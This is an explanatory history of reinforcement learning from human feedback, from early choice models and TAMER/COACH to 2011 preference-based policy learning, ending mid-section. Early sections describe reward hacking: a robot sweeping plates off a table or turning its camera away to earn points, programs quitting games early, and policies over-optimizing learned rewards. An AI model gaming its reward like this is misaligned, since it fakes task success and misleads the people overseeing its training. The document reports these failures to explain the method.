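# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its academic origins and how industry scaled it

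## How learning from human preferences works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare two pieces of behavior, or two written answers, and say which is better. A program fits a scoring rule to their choices, and further training pushes the system toward behavior that the rule scores highly. Researchers developed the method on robots, simulations and video games. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, the chat assistant OpenAI released in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several stages in training current language models.

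### Goals that are easy to recognize and hard to write down

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs its goal expressed as a number, which is easy for some tasks. In Lambert's example, a thermostat should hold a room at 70°F, so the designer awards one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and none otherwise.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a harder case, a robot that should clean a table. It is not clear how to write "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. If the designer awards a point for every object that disappears from the camera's view, the robot can earn every point by sweeping the plates onto the floor or turning the camera to the wall. A person watching a short video would spot the problem at once, even if they could not write a correct formula themselves.

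Patching the formula tends to produce new problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this usually happens. A reward for complete success may come too rarely for a system to learn from, so the designer adds points for things that normally accompany success. Those things have no value in themselves, and the system can collect the points without ever doing the job. This is called reward hacking. The survey's examples include programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

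The table-cleaning robot can carry the rest of the vocabulary. At each step it receives an observation, say a camera image and the angles of its joints, and takes an action, a command to its motors. Its policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, by which it chooses the next action. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, and a short piece of one is a segment. A reward function gives a number to each step. Reinforcement learning is then organized trial and error: run the policy, add up the rewards, adjust the network so that actions which led to high totals become more likely, and run it again. (Many versions count later rewards for somewhat less than early ones.)

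### The training loop

To replace the formula, a person judges a small sample of the system's behavior, and a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human judgments, scores the rest. Christiano and colleagues rule out having a person score every step because modern systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and someone would have to watch all of it.

For the robot, one turn of the loop goes like this:

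1. The robot works at the table under its current policy, and the computer records the trajectories.
2. The computer picks pairs of segments and shows them to a person as short video clips. She marks which clip is better, or calls it a tie. If she cannot compare them, the pair drops out.
3. The computer adjusts the reward model until its scores agree as well as possible with all the judgments so far.
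4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's total. No person takes part in this step.
5. The improved policy produces new behavior, and the loop starts again with fresh comparisons.

The last step matters because early clips show a robot flailing, and a reward model fitted to them has no basis for telling a well-wiped table from a smeared one. Once the policy improves, it produces behavior unlike anything the person has judged, and the reward model's scores for that behavior are guesswork. Online collection means gathering new judgments on the current policy's outputs while training continues. Christiano and colleagues report that it improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

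Splitting the work in two also has practical advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, for which good tools exist, and that developers can test the reward model by itself before they train anything against it. With the split, developers can also train the reward model on human judgments of a few trajectories and still use all the others to train the policy.

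Over-optimization is also a persistent weakness of this method. It occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after people stop finding the results better. The reward model only estimates human preferences from a limited number of comparisons, and further optimization tends to lead the policy to behaviors that the model scores too highly.

Lambert describes how the same loop applies to language models, with different components. The policy is the language model, the observation is the user's question, and the action is the entire answer. One question and its answer usually make a complete trajectory, and the reward model gives the whole answer a single number. A robot's policy traditionally starts with random settings, but the language model can already write, so much of the work is improving it without damaging its existing abilities.

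### From comparisons to scores

Step 3 needs a bridge between a choice ("the left clip") and a number. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 and that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Let $R_A$ be the reward model's total over segment A, and $R_B$ its total over segment B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

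$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Here the clips correspond to the players, and the person's choice between two clips corresponds to the result of a match.

The prediction then has to meet the actual judgment. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Write $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the person chose A, the reverse if she chose B, and one half each for a tie. For one comparison the loss is

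$$\text{loss} = -\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)$$

and fitting the reward model means changing its parameters to make the sum of these losses small. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for algorithms of this kind, describes the task as binary classification: given two segments, predict which one the teacher picked.

If two clips of the robot have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, that the person will prefer the first. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, if she does, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, if she prefers the second. Training moves the scores slightly further apart if she prefers the first clip and closer together if she prefers the second. The correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip she did not choose, so it is about 2.7 times as large when she prefers the second.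 If she calls it a tie, the loss is about 0.81, which the model could lower to 0.69 by giving the clips equal scores.

Adding 100 to both scores gives the clips 101.2 and 100.2, but the difference is still 1.0. Every probability and loss stays the same, because the common factor $e^{100}$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level. If a robot's shift always lasts the same number of steps, the best policy is the same at every level. If the robot can end its shift early, the level can change the best policy. When all rewards are below zero, it does best to stop at once, and when all are above zero, it does best to keep going as long as it can, though both versions fit the human judgments equally well. The level therefore has to be set by convention. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward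 to zero, noting that the rewards' "position" is "underdetermined by our learning problem."

Multiplying the scores, however, does change the prediction. Doubling them to 2.4 and 0.4 raises it from 0.73 to 0.88. The size of the gap between two scores therefore has a meaning: it reflects how consistently people prefer one clip to the other. If 73 people in 100 prefer the first clip, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(73/27)$, almost exactly 1. If all 100 prefer it, there is no best-fitting difference, because a wider gap always lowers the loss, and the developer has to limit the scores by other means.

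This method relies on a simple model of the human judge. The model assumes that a judge's chance of error shrinks toward zero as the gap between two clips' scores grows. Tired people make mistakes even when the gap is large, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. *B-Pref* leaves judges' systematic biases out of the formula and acknowledges that this could lead to poor inferences about what they want. Lambert adds that measured preferences may not be transitive. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can represent those preferences. Disagreement between judges can also look like indifference. If half of them like a fast robot and half like a careful one, their votes split evenly and the two clips receive about the same score, as they would if every judge were indifferent.

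### Why comparisons

People could also teach the robot by doing the job themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behavior, while imitation learning copies the behavior directly, without inferring a reward. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* treats learning from preferences as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning because both infer a person's hidden reward function, though preference learning uses the person's choices instead of demonstrations.

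Demonstrations are often poorer evidence of what a person wants than her choices between behaviors. Kaufmann and colleagues list four difficulties with demonstrations: (1) many different reward functions can explain the same behavior, (2) someone has to be able to perform the task well, (3) the trained system struggles to do better than its teacher, and (4) people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the second difficulty with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human's, so people can judge its behavior even though they can't demonstrate it. Choices also show what to avoid, which demonstrations leave out.

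Demonstrations, however, are much better than comparisons for getting a system started. If a robot never touches the table, a judge comparing two clips of it has almost no basis for preferring one. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore describe the two kinds of teaching as complementary, with demonstrations providing the initial ability and feedback refining it. Language-model developers follow the same order. They first train the model further on example answers that people wrote or chose, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then use comparisons.

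The other alternative to comparisons is numerical ratings. Lambert gives a typical scale from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). One judge's 3 may be another's 4, and the same judge may grow stricter over an afternoon, whereas "the left one is better" needs no shared scale. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a failed attempt to train machine translation on five-star ratings of translated product titles in online commerce. Because similar methods succeeded with simulated feedback, the paper attributes the failure to unreliable ratings. This is evidence against noisy ratings more than against ratings in general, since trained raters with clear instructions might do much better.

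Comparisons are simple but carry little information. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so the method needs many of them. A choice also doesn't show whether either option is good. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer in a dataset is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

### The names

The older name for the field is preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the setting to two 2011 papers, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which introduced it independently. They say the term RLHF came later as an alternative, and for it they cite *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and two 2022 texts from OpenAI.

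That account may well be right about the abbreviation, but the words are older. A 2012 conference paper, listed in the bibliography of *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), was titled "Reinforcement learning from human reward." In 2017 Christiano and colleagues described several earlier experiments as "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback." A year later the translation paper on reliability described "RL from human feedback" as a growing area that included the 2017 work. The full phrase had appeared in a title by August 2021, when Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2021) published *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, four months before the Anthropic paper. Researchers had therefore used the phrase as a description for at least four years before it became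 an abbreviated label.

For a while, the method's name depended mostly on who was writing. In November 2021, *B-Pref* classified the 2017 algorithm as preference-based reinforcement learning. In December, Askell and colleagues cited the same algorithm as RLHF. Lambert recalls a third name from those years, "reinforcement learning from human preferences."

The two names have since come to mean different things. Kaufmann and colleagues use the older name for learning from comparisons and rankings, and RLHF for a wider family of methods that also learn from numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. They present this as their own reading of current usage, which varies. Some authors restrict the older name to methods that train the policy directly from preferences, without a reward model, while others also include methods that use one. A change of name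 in the literature is therefore weak evidence that the method changed.

### Inventing and scaling

Most questions of credit in this history depend on what "invent" and "scale" mean. In this report, inventing a method means being the first to state a particular combination of parts and show that it works. Having all the parts, such as a formula for choices, a learning algorithm and a set of human judgments, is not enough, and neither is describing the combination without running it. Scaling a method means making it work on larger problems while keeping the human time, computing and money it requires manageable.

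Scaling up a method is not always separate from inventing one, because parts of the old method can fail on a larger problem and need new replacements. For example, Christiano and colleagues write that the basic approach "has been considered previously" and name scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning as their key contribution, but they had to use different learning algorithms and reward models from their predecessors because of the complexity of their tasks.

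## Models of choice and machines taught by people, 1927 to 2010

By 2010, researchers had built nearly all the parts of RLHF, though mostly for other purposes. Psychologists and statisticians had developed ways to turn choices into scores. Computer scientists fitted such scores to backgammon moves and web pages, inferred goals from demonstrations, and let people train programs with rewards and punishments.

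### Scores from choices

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. In his law of comparative judgment (1927), he assumed that a person's impression of an item varies in strength from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around some average. When she compares two items, she picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions of A and B vary independently and by the same amount $\sigma$, around averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the probability that she picks A is

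$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. People's inconsistency is what makes the measurement possible. How often they change their minds about two crimes gives the distance between them on the scale.

Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on chess tournaments in which some pairs of players had met more often than others, so counting wins was unfair. He gave each player a positive strength $u$, set the probability that A beats B at $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time, and it is now named after them, although Zermelo had it first. Writing each strength as $e^R$ gives the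 formula used for reward models today.

In practice, Thurstone's formula and Bradley and Terry's give similar predictions. If people prefer A to B 70 percent of the time, and B to C 70 percent of the time, Bradley and Terry's formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 84 percent of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 85 percent.

Both predictions rely on a single scale, which can't represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 percent of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts an even split for every pair.

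The psychologist R. Duncan Luce asked in 1959 what general principle would lead to a formula of this kind. His choice axiom holds that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer (provided that no option is a certain choice). If people choose tea over coffee two to one, they should still do so when someone adds juice to the menu. It follows that every option $x$ has a positive score $v(x)$, and that the probability of choosing it from a set $S$ is

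$$P_S(x) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)}$$

With two options this is Bradley and Terry's formula again.

The economist Gerard Debreu soon showed a problem with the axiom using an example about records. Suppose a listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60 percent of the time, so their scores are in the ratio 3 to 2. The shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. Luce's formula gives Debussy 3/(3+2+2), or 43 percent. But the listener would presumably still choose Debussy about 60 percent of the time and divide the rest between the two Beethoven recordings. Adding the second recording would therefore change the odds between Debussy and the first Beethoven recording, which the axiom rules out.

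Showing people only two items at a time avoids this problem, but context can affect a choice in other ways. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert notes that how a screen presents the options influences which one people prefer. He adds that a judge's preferences may shift while she labels a long series of examples, though the model treats every judgment as independent.

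An older dispute is about whether such a scale measures anything. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the premises that RLHF took from earlier fields, beginning with the premises that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured. Some economists doubt the second, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. The dispute hardly matters for predicting choices, because scores that predict well are useful whatever they measure. It matters more when a model is trained to maximize the score, which can lead to over-optimization.

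### Learning to rank

In 1988, Tesauro applied learning from comparisons to neural networks in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. He was working at IBM on programs that play backgammon. An earlier network of his had learned from numerical scores for individual moves, but he saw two problems with scores. An expert would need far too long to score every legal move, including the many bad ones the network needs in its training data to avoid rating everything highly. Experts also don't think in absolute scores. It is much easier to record an expert's games and note which move the expert chose from those available.

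Each recorded choice then yields a set of comparisons in which the position after the chosen move is better than the position after each alternative. Tesauro's network took two positions as input and learned to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was.

An ordinary network trained this way can rank positions inconsistently. It might rank A above B when A is on the left but B above A when the sides are swapped, or it might rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro prevented both problems by splitting the network into two matching halves. Each half received only one position and reduced it to a single number, and the output depended on the two numbers. Because numbers have a consistent order, the network's rankings did too. Each half could also evaluate a position on its own. Tesauro's design had essentially the structure of a modern reward model, 29 years before Christiano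 and colleagues used one to train programs to play video games.

The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. On the largest and hardest class of positions, the new network chose the same move as he did 65 percent of the time, up from 58 percent for the score-trained network, and it used about 300 adjustable weights instead of 8,000. The network's share of games won rose from 59 to 64 percent against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, and from about 35 to 42 percent against Tesauro. On one of the four smaller classes of positions, the new network did slightly worse than the old one. The two networks also encoded the board differently, so training on comparisons may not explain all of the improvement.

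Tesauro's program rated each legal move and played the one it rated highest, so it did not need reinforcement learning. Backgammon also has a clear winner, so a program doesn't need a person to tell it the goal. When the rules supply the reward, human preferences are convenient, but better methods can replace them. Tesauro's later program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) describes it partly as a test of that approach against training on expert examples. TD-Gammon became a much stronger player than the earlier program.

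Search engines have no such rulebook, and they became the main use for learned rankings. In 2002, Thorsten Joachims inferred comparisons from people's clicks. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, she probably prefers the third. He fitted a ranking support vector machine, which finds a weighted sum of page features that scores the preferred page above the other by a clear margin. It allows some violations but penalizes them. In 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft published RankNet, which replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. It combined the Bradley-Terry formula with the cross-entropy loss, as Christiano and colleagues later did for clips of behavior.

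These systems learned from whatever comparisons they had. In 2007, Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh studied how a program should choose which comparison to request next. In their example, a computer graphics user wants a material to have a particular look and can recognize the right image, but doesn't know which settings would produce it. The program showed the user pairs of images, fitted a Thurstone-style model that also estimated the uncertainty in its predictions, and picked new images likely to improve on the best so far. This kind of preference elicitation saves human effort, the scarcest resource in all these methods.

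Yisong Yue and colleagues posed a related problem in 2009 called dueling bandits. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the classic problem is to find the best of several machines while losing as little money as possible. In their version, the program picks two options and is told only which one won, not a payout. Its penalty grows with how far both options fall short of the best. To guarantee good results, they had to assume that the options have a consistent order, which cyclic preferences violate.

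In all of this work, a person judged one finished item that the program had chosen, such as a web page, an image or a list of results. A robot may take hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and researchers in robotics and control took a different approach to that problem.

### Goals from demonstrations

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They looked for a reward function under which an expert's recorded behavior is the best possible, and noted that this problem has too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behavior equally good, so it fits any demonstration.

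The less trivial solutions are just as numerous. Take any function $\psi$ that assigns a number to each situation $s$, and add to the reward at step $t$ the quantity

$$\gamma\,\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the factor by which each step's delay reduces the value of a reward. Over a long trajectory nearly all the added terms cancel, because the $\psi(s_{t+1})$ of one step reappears with a minus sign in the next. Only $-\psi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting point and on nothing the robot does. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had proved in 1999 that such changes never alter the best policy. A perfect demonstration therefore fits infinitely many reward functions, and more demonstrations of the same policy don't narrow them down.

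To choose among the reward functions that fit the expert's behavior, Ng and Russell favored one under which the expert's actions beat the next-best actions by as much as possible, with a penalty for large rewards. This tie-breaker is reasonable, but it is the designers' own preference, and the expert's real goal may not satisfy it.

Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way around the problem in 2004. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For driving, those might be which lane the car is in and how close it is to the next one. Write $\mu$ for the discounted totals of the features that a policy collects on average, and $w$ for the unknown weights. The policy's expected total reward is $w \cdot \mu$, and so for a learner and an expert

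$$|w \cdot \mu_{\text{learner}} - w \cdot \mu_{\text{expert}}| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu_{\text{learner}} - \mu_{\text{expert}}\|$$

If the learner's feature totals match the expert's, it earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm chooses weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the expert's advantage is small. In a highway simulator, it learned several driving styles from short demonstrations, including one that aimed to hit other cars.

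By 2004 a program was already fitting a reward function to evidence from a person, running reinforcement learning on the result, and repeating the process. But it needed someone who could do the task, and matching an expert's totals only guarantees performance about as good as the expert's. This was acceptable for model helicopters because skilled pilots exist. Abbeel, Adam Coates and Ng used these pilots' flights to teach a helicopter loops and rolls.

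It is hard to say how much RLHF owes to this work. The two problems are closely related, but that alone is not good evidence that RLHF grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues find little mention of inverse reinforcement learning in the RLHF literature, which they attribute to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF.

### People as the source of reward

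A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say "good" or "bad" while a machine attempts it. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an early public trial in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users met and talked. Every few minutes, a program chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, raising a topic, commenting on the mood of the room or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Hugging or spanking the program also counted as reward or punishment, but with less weight.

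The designers kept a separate set of learned values for each user and combined those of the people in the room, so that each user's training would have a visible effect and a few enthusiasts wouldn't decide how Cobot treated everyone. In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 people gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Most people soon lost interest, with 218 of the 254 giving feedback 20 times or fewer.

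Cobot learned clear preferences from the few users who kept giving feedback. The most active, "User M", gave feedback 594 times and liked a word game called a roll call, which Cobot learned to choose for that user with probability 0.99. Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users grew bored with things they had once liked, and that those who got what they wanted stopped bothering to reward it. The decline, which would normally mean that learning had failed, was therefore partly a sign of success.

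From 2006 on, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied the teachers more closely, in experiments where people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. The robot's learning algorithm added people's rewards to those from the environment and tried to maximize the total. The teachers gave more praise than punishment, and they often used rewards to guide the robot toward what it should do next, although the algorithm treated every reward as feedback on what it had just done.

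Treating praise as ordinary reward can also teach a machine the wrong behavior. If a trainer praises a robot dog for each step toward a door, the dog can collect praise indefinitely by stepping back and approaching again. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier research in which such "positive reward cycles" were common.

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, avoids these cycles by not adding up rewards at all. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, assumed that a human trainer already considers the long-term effects of an action when she judges it. If she approves of where a Tetris piece has landed, she has taken into account what the placement will do to the rest of the game. The program then only needs to predict her approval and choose the action with the highest prediction. In the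 fuller version, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the program repeats these steps:

1. It reads the trainer's feedback since the last step. One key means good and another means bad, and repeated presses can make the signal stronger.
2. If she pressed nothing, it skips to step 4. Silence may only mean that she has looked away or is satisfied.
3. Otherwise it subtracts the feedback it had predicted from the feedback it received, and adjusts its prediction model to reduce the error. For Tetris the model is a weighted sum of features of the board.
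4. It looks at the current situation and predicts her feedback for each possible action.
5. It takes the action with the highest prediction and waits for the next step.

The program has no separate mechanism for trying new moves. If it keeps making a bad move, the trainer keeps punishing it until it predicts less approval for that move than for some other move, which it then tries. This works as long as the trainer recognizes bad moves, but the program won't discover a good move that she doesn't know about.

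In fast tasks, TAMER also has to account for the trainer's reaction time, which is at least 0.2 seconds. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the program acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer presses a key, the action she means has passed. TAMER therefore spreads the credit over recent actions, in proportion to the probability that each was the one she meant. For Mountain Car, it treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

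Nine people trained Tetris programs. Knox and Stone's instructions told them to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes for the real experiment. The results come from each trainer's third run, set against published figures for programs that learned without a teacher:

| Method | Lines cleared per game, game 3 | Lines per game at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
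| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was by far the quickest to reach a decent level, but the best of the others eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the program further. The pattern was similar but less pronounced in Mountain Car, which had nineteen trainers. The four without a computer-science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

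The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can speed up learning, but weaker evidence that they can teach a goal nobody can write down, because the trainers knew the aim was to clear lines, which a computer can count. Knox and Stone then combined human feedback with the task's own reward in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). This uses the strengths of both but again requires a written goal.

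### A moving standard

TAMER's model predicts a trainer's feedback, which may change during training. In 2008, Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as a program improved, so they chose a model that gives recent feedback more weight. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback changes as the program improves and argued that such changes called for a different algorithm.

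They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dogs followed a script. In the first two attempts they behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the worker's group, and in the third they all behaved tolerably. The first step of the third attempt was therefore the same for everyone, but its rating depended on what the dog had done before. Workers whose dog had been bad gave it 9.8 points on average, those whose dog had been tolerable gave −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave −10.8.

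MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total when the policy chooses the first action too. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behavior. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. A dog that always takes the worst route deserves +1 for trying the middle one, but once it always takes the best route, the middle one earns −1. When the dog has fully adopted a good action, the advantage of that action is zero, which would explain why satisfied trainers stop giving feedback, as Cobot's users did.

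Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't build a model of the trainer. It uses each piece of feedback $f$ directly to change the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(s,a)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and punishment moves it in the opposite direction.

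An experiment with a small wheeled robot showed why the difference matters. The trainer used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once, it drove off. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so the single small reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action. MacGlashan and colleagues tried to teach the robot five behaviors with COACH, and it learned each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it failed to learn the two that combined simpler skills.

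The evidence against fixed feedback is stronger than the evidence for COACH. One of the paper's authors trained the robot, using teaching strategies that COACH was designed to exploit. The dog experiment also only partly fits the advantage function. A dog that repeats its usual tolerable behavior has an advantage of zero, yet workers gave it the harshest ratings. They seem to have compared the dog with its past behavior and with what they wanted from it.

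*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that the original COACH does not discount delayed rewards. If a trainer simply reports the reward for each step, COACH can settle on a policy that waits too long for a distant gain. The 2021 paper corrects this by weighting each update by the delay, and proves that the new version converges whether the trainer reports rewards, right and wrong actions, or advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to the video game Minecraft, using a policy that learned from raw pixels.

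RLHF nevertheless kept TAMER's learned model of the trainer, which COACH discarded. Such a model can score behavior while the trainer is away. Without one, COACH stops learning as soon as the trainer stops responding.

### The combination still missing in 2010

Cobot used reinforcement learning on human feedback but had no model to extend that feedback to new cases. TAMER had such a model, but Knox and Stone wrote that their algorithm "should not be seen as a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm." Abbeel and Ng used reinforcement learning with a learned reward function, but they learned it from demonstrations. Tesauro trained his system on comparisons of single moves, and the designers of search engines trained theirs on comparisons of finished pages. None of these systems learned its goal solely from comparisons of whole stretches of behavior. Akrour and Cheng, each with colleagues, began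 work on that approach in 2011.

Comparing whole behaviors reduces several problems trainers had run into. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* points out that judging trajectories is much less demanding than judging separate actions, because the trainer can see the outcome. Her reaction time no longer matters, since she judges after the fact. A shifting standard also does less harm, because a trainer who has become stricter will think less of both clips but may well still prefer the same one.

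But a comparison doesn't show which of the many actions in a clip made it better. TAMER's trainers worked that out themselves with each key press. When people compare whole trajectories, the machine has to work it out, and for that it needs reinforcement learning again.

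## Preference-based reinforcement learning, 2011 to 2016

In 2011, two groups independently presented ways to learn behavior from comparisons at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. Their papers appear in the same volume of the proceedings, and neither cites the other. The method from the Paris group, which is much closer to modern RLHF, compared whole behaviors because the group worked with robots whose task nobody could describe or demonstrate. The German group distrusted the arbitrary numbers in reward functions, so it compared single actions instead.

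### Ranking whole behaviors

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small, cheap and possibly unreliable robots. A swarm's designer knows what the group should achieve but not what each robot should do, so she can't write a reward function for one robot, and she can hardly take its place to demonstrate the behavior. Simulating the swarm is also difficult, because the computation required grows faster than the swarm and real robots differ slightly from one another. But she can usually tell which of two attempts is better by watching them.

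Their method repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy to the expert.
2. She ranks it against the policies she has already seen.
3. The program fits a score to her rankings.
4. The robot looks for a policy with a higher score, trying out candidates without her, and demonstrates the best one next.

This is essentially the loop that Christiano and colleagues used six years later, including the online collection of new judgments.

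To fit a score, the program needs a description of each behavior. The weights of the robot's neural network are a poor choice, because a tiny change in them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. Akrour and colleagues used the robot's own record of its sensor readings and motor commands, so nobody has to tell the program what a wall is or where the goal lies. Whenever a reading differs by more than a set amount from every stored reading, the program stores it as a new "sensorimotor state". It then describes a run by a histogram $\mu$, the fraction of time the robot spent in or near each state.

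The score of a run is a weighted sum, $J(\mu) = \langle w, \mu \rangle$, with one weight per state. A ranking support vector machine, the method Joachims had used for search results, finds the weights by solving

$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_{i>j} \xi_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \mu_i \rangle - \langle w, \mu_j \rangle \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}, \quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

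for every pair in which the expert ranked run $i$ above run $j$. The constraint asks the better run to score at least one point more. Each $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far a pair falls short of that, $C$ sets the price of falling short, and the first term keeps the weights small.

Suppose the program has stored only two states, "open floor" and "near a wall". One run spends 80 percent of its time on open floor and 20 percent near a wall, the other does the reverse, and the expert prefers the first. With $C = 1$, the best weights are 0.6 for open floor and −0.6 for walls. The runs then score 0.36 and −0.36, a difference of 0.72, so $\xi$ is 0.28. Larger weights could reduce $\xi$ to zero, but the penalty on the weights would rise by more than $\xi$ fell.

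Because the histogram records fractions of time, this score works much like a reward function that gives +0.6 for each step on open floor and −0.6 for each step near a wall. Akrour and colleagues describe it as a "system of values" that the robot can carry on board and use to assess itself.

The score gives the robot no reason to explore, because a state the robot has never visited has a weight of zero. The program therefore adds a bonus for behaving differently from every earlier demonstration. It increases this bonus after a demonstration that improves on the previous one and decreases it after a failure.

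The search is evolutionary. The program runs seven random variations of its current best policy and keeps the best. In the main experiment it did this ten times between demonstrations, so for each run the expert ranked, the robot made 70 that she never saw.

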